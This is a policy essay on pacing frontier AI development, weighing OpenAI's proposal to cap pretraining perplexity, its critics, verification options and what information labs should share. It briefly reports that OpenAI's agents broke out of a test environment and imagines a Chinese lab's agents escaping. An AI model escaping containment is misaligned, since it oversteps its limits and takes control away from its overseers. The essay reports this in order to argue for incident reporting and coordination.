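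In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure from an earlier stage of a model's development. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(x), where x is the probability it gave to the token that came next. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, which is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

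Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from learning to predict, so progress in prediction is a good guide to progress in general. Under the central proposal, quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

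OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Developers would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level in about four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI says it used a small amount of text for the test.

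Perplexity is well suited to verification because it is a single number that shows a lot about a developer's progress and very little about its methods. Few other measures meet both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements so well. Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures still gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

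Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but thinks a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more *reinforcement learning*, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

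The evidence for that objection is strong. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. A perplexity limit in force from 2023 to 2025 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

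In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates the gap using models that anyone can download. Among these, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading laboratories, a perplexity limit would stretch a year's progress to about 23 months, with a range of 16 to 34. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly if developers put all their effort into methods the limit still allowed. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, halving the speed of development counts as pacing only if safety research moves at least half as fast as unrestrained development.

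Comparing laboratories is difficult too. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which nobody else can use. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens, which makes their perplexity look lower. Suppose two models predict a piece of code equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one divides the code into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their average losses per token are 0.7 and 0.5. A common limit that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic long before OpenAI, so neither company is a neutral judge of the idea. A referee could solve this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared text for every laboratory.

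Larsen and colleagues are more worried about research that would continue under the limit. Companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Somebody could steal the unused discoveries, or a company that broke the agreement could apply them all at once and quickly return to something close to the original trend. That would make cheating faster and leave monitors less time to respond. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help, provided somebody outside the companies judged compliance, but they would prefer that it also limit research into training methods.

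Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose instead limiting the computing power a company spends on making models more capable. They count doubtful cases as capability work because leaving out an activity that speeds up AI does more harm than including one that doesn't. The limit would cover reinforcement learning, which perplexity does not capture. But an inspector would have to know what each large block of computing was for, which would reveal far more than a single perplexity score.

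Kaplan is right about a limit on perplexity alone, but Pachocki also asked for other measurements, so they disagree less than their exchange suggested. For an agreement between the United States and China, I expect that taking measurements in order of difficulty would matter more than finding a perfect metric. The agreement would start with chips, then move to computing power by purpose, and use a common test score as a cross-check.

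### Who can safely know what

Verification covers information that one side demands. Developers also hold information that would make everyone safer if they volunteered it. The models in the earlier sections suggest that the effect of sharing on a race depends on the kind of information shared.

| Information | Effect if rivals learn it | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Makes every competitor's precautions cheaper | Everyone, in most cases |
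| Incident reports | Warns rivals of a shared danger, with some hint of capability | Rivals, after removal of sensitive details |
| Hazard warnings | Protects defenders but may provoke pursuit | The public in outline, defenders in detail |
| Capability levels | Calms a lopsided race, inflames a close one | A trusted third party |
| Intentions | Depends on whether the promise is conditional | Rivals, with evidence |

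Safety methods are the easiest to share, because precautions taken by whoever wins the race protect everyone. Methods that also make models more capable are harder to share. Training with human feedback, for example, began partly as safety research but later made chatbots much more useful and much easier to sell.

A good incident report covers what went wrong, why, and what stopped it. It can usually leave out how the system worked without losing its value as a warning. When OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test environment, rivals learned something about the agents' skill at hacking, and also that their own test environments might not hold. The second lesson seems to have mattered more, as the disclosure led to calls for restraint.

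Hazard warnings need two channels, for the reason Ding gives: a confidential route for the most advanced laboratories makes public warnings less provocative.

A third party would be most useful for sharing information about capability levels. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of rivals' strength makes a race safer unless small leads are decisive, and nobody can be sure which kind of race this is, or when it might change. A third party could collect every laboratory's level and announce only whether any had crossed an agreed limit. Laboratories would then learn what they need to keep pacing, without the one in second place finding out that it was, for example, three weeks behind. This arrangement might also raise fewer concerns under competition law, since companies would not exchange commercial plans directly.

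"We will stop if you do" is worth announcing, because two frightened actors can stop together only if each expects the other to. But announcing "We will stop whatever you do" encourages a confident rival to carry on. An actor could make either statement without meaning it, so rivals also need evidence. Whether a competitor has actually slowed down is the only thing they need to know quickly and in full.

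### From a proposal to working channels

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed that developers and outside testers who find a dangerous capability in an AI model report it to a single coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would judge how urgent the report was and pass it to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences. The idea comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a program customarily tells the people who can repair it before making it public.

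Parts of this now exist, though not as one system. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A California law passed the same year requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects some employees who raise concerns. Anthropic's Project Glasswing came closest to the original idea, since it gave defenders time to repair their software before a dangerous capability became widely available. But Anthropic chose the recipients itself, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted a public official to choose them.

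All of these channels run within one country or among its companies. A Chinese laboratory whose agents escaped would have no established way to warn American ones. Trump and Xi discussed a notification arrangement in September, but it is still mostly an intention. Incident reports would be a sensible first use for it. They reveal less than disclosing capability levels would, they are useful even to a government that doesn't plan to slow down, and each side could learn from small incidents whether the other reports honestly.
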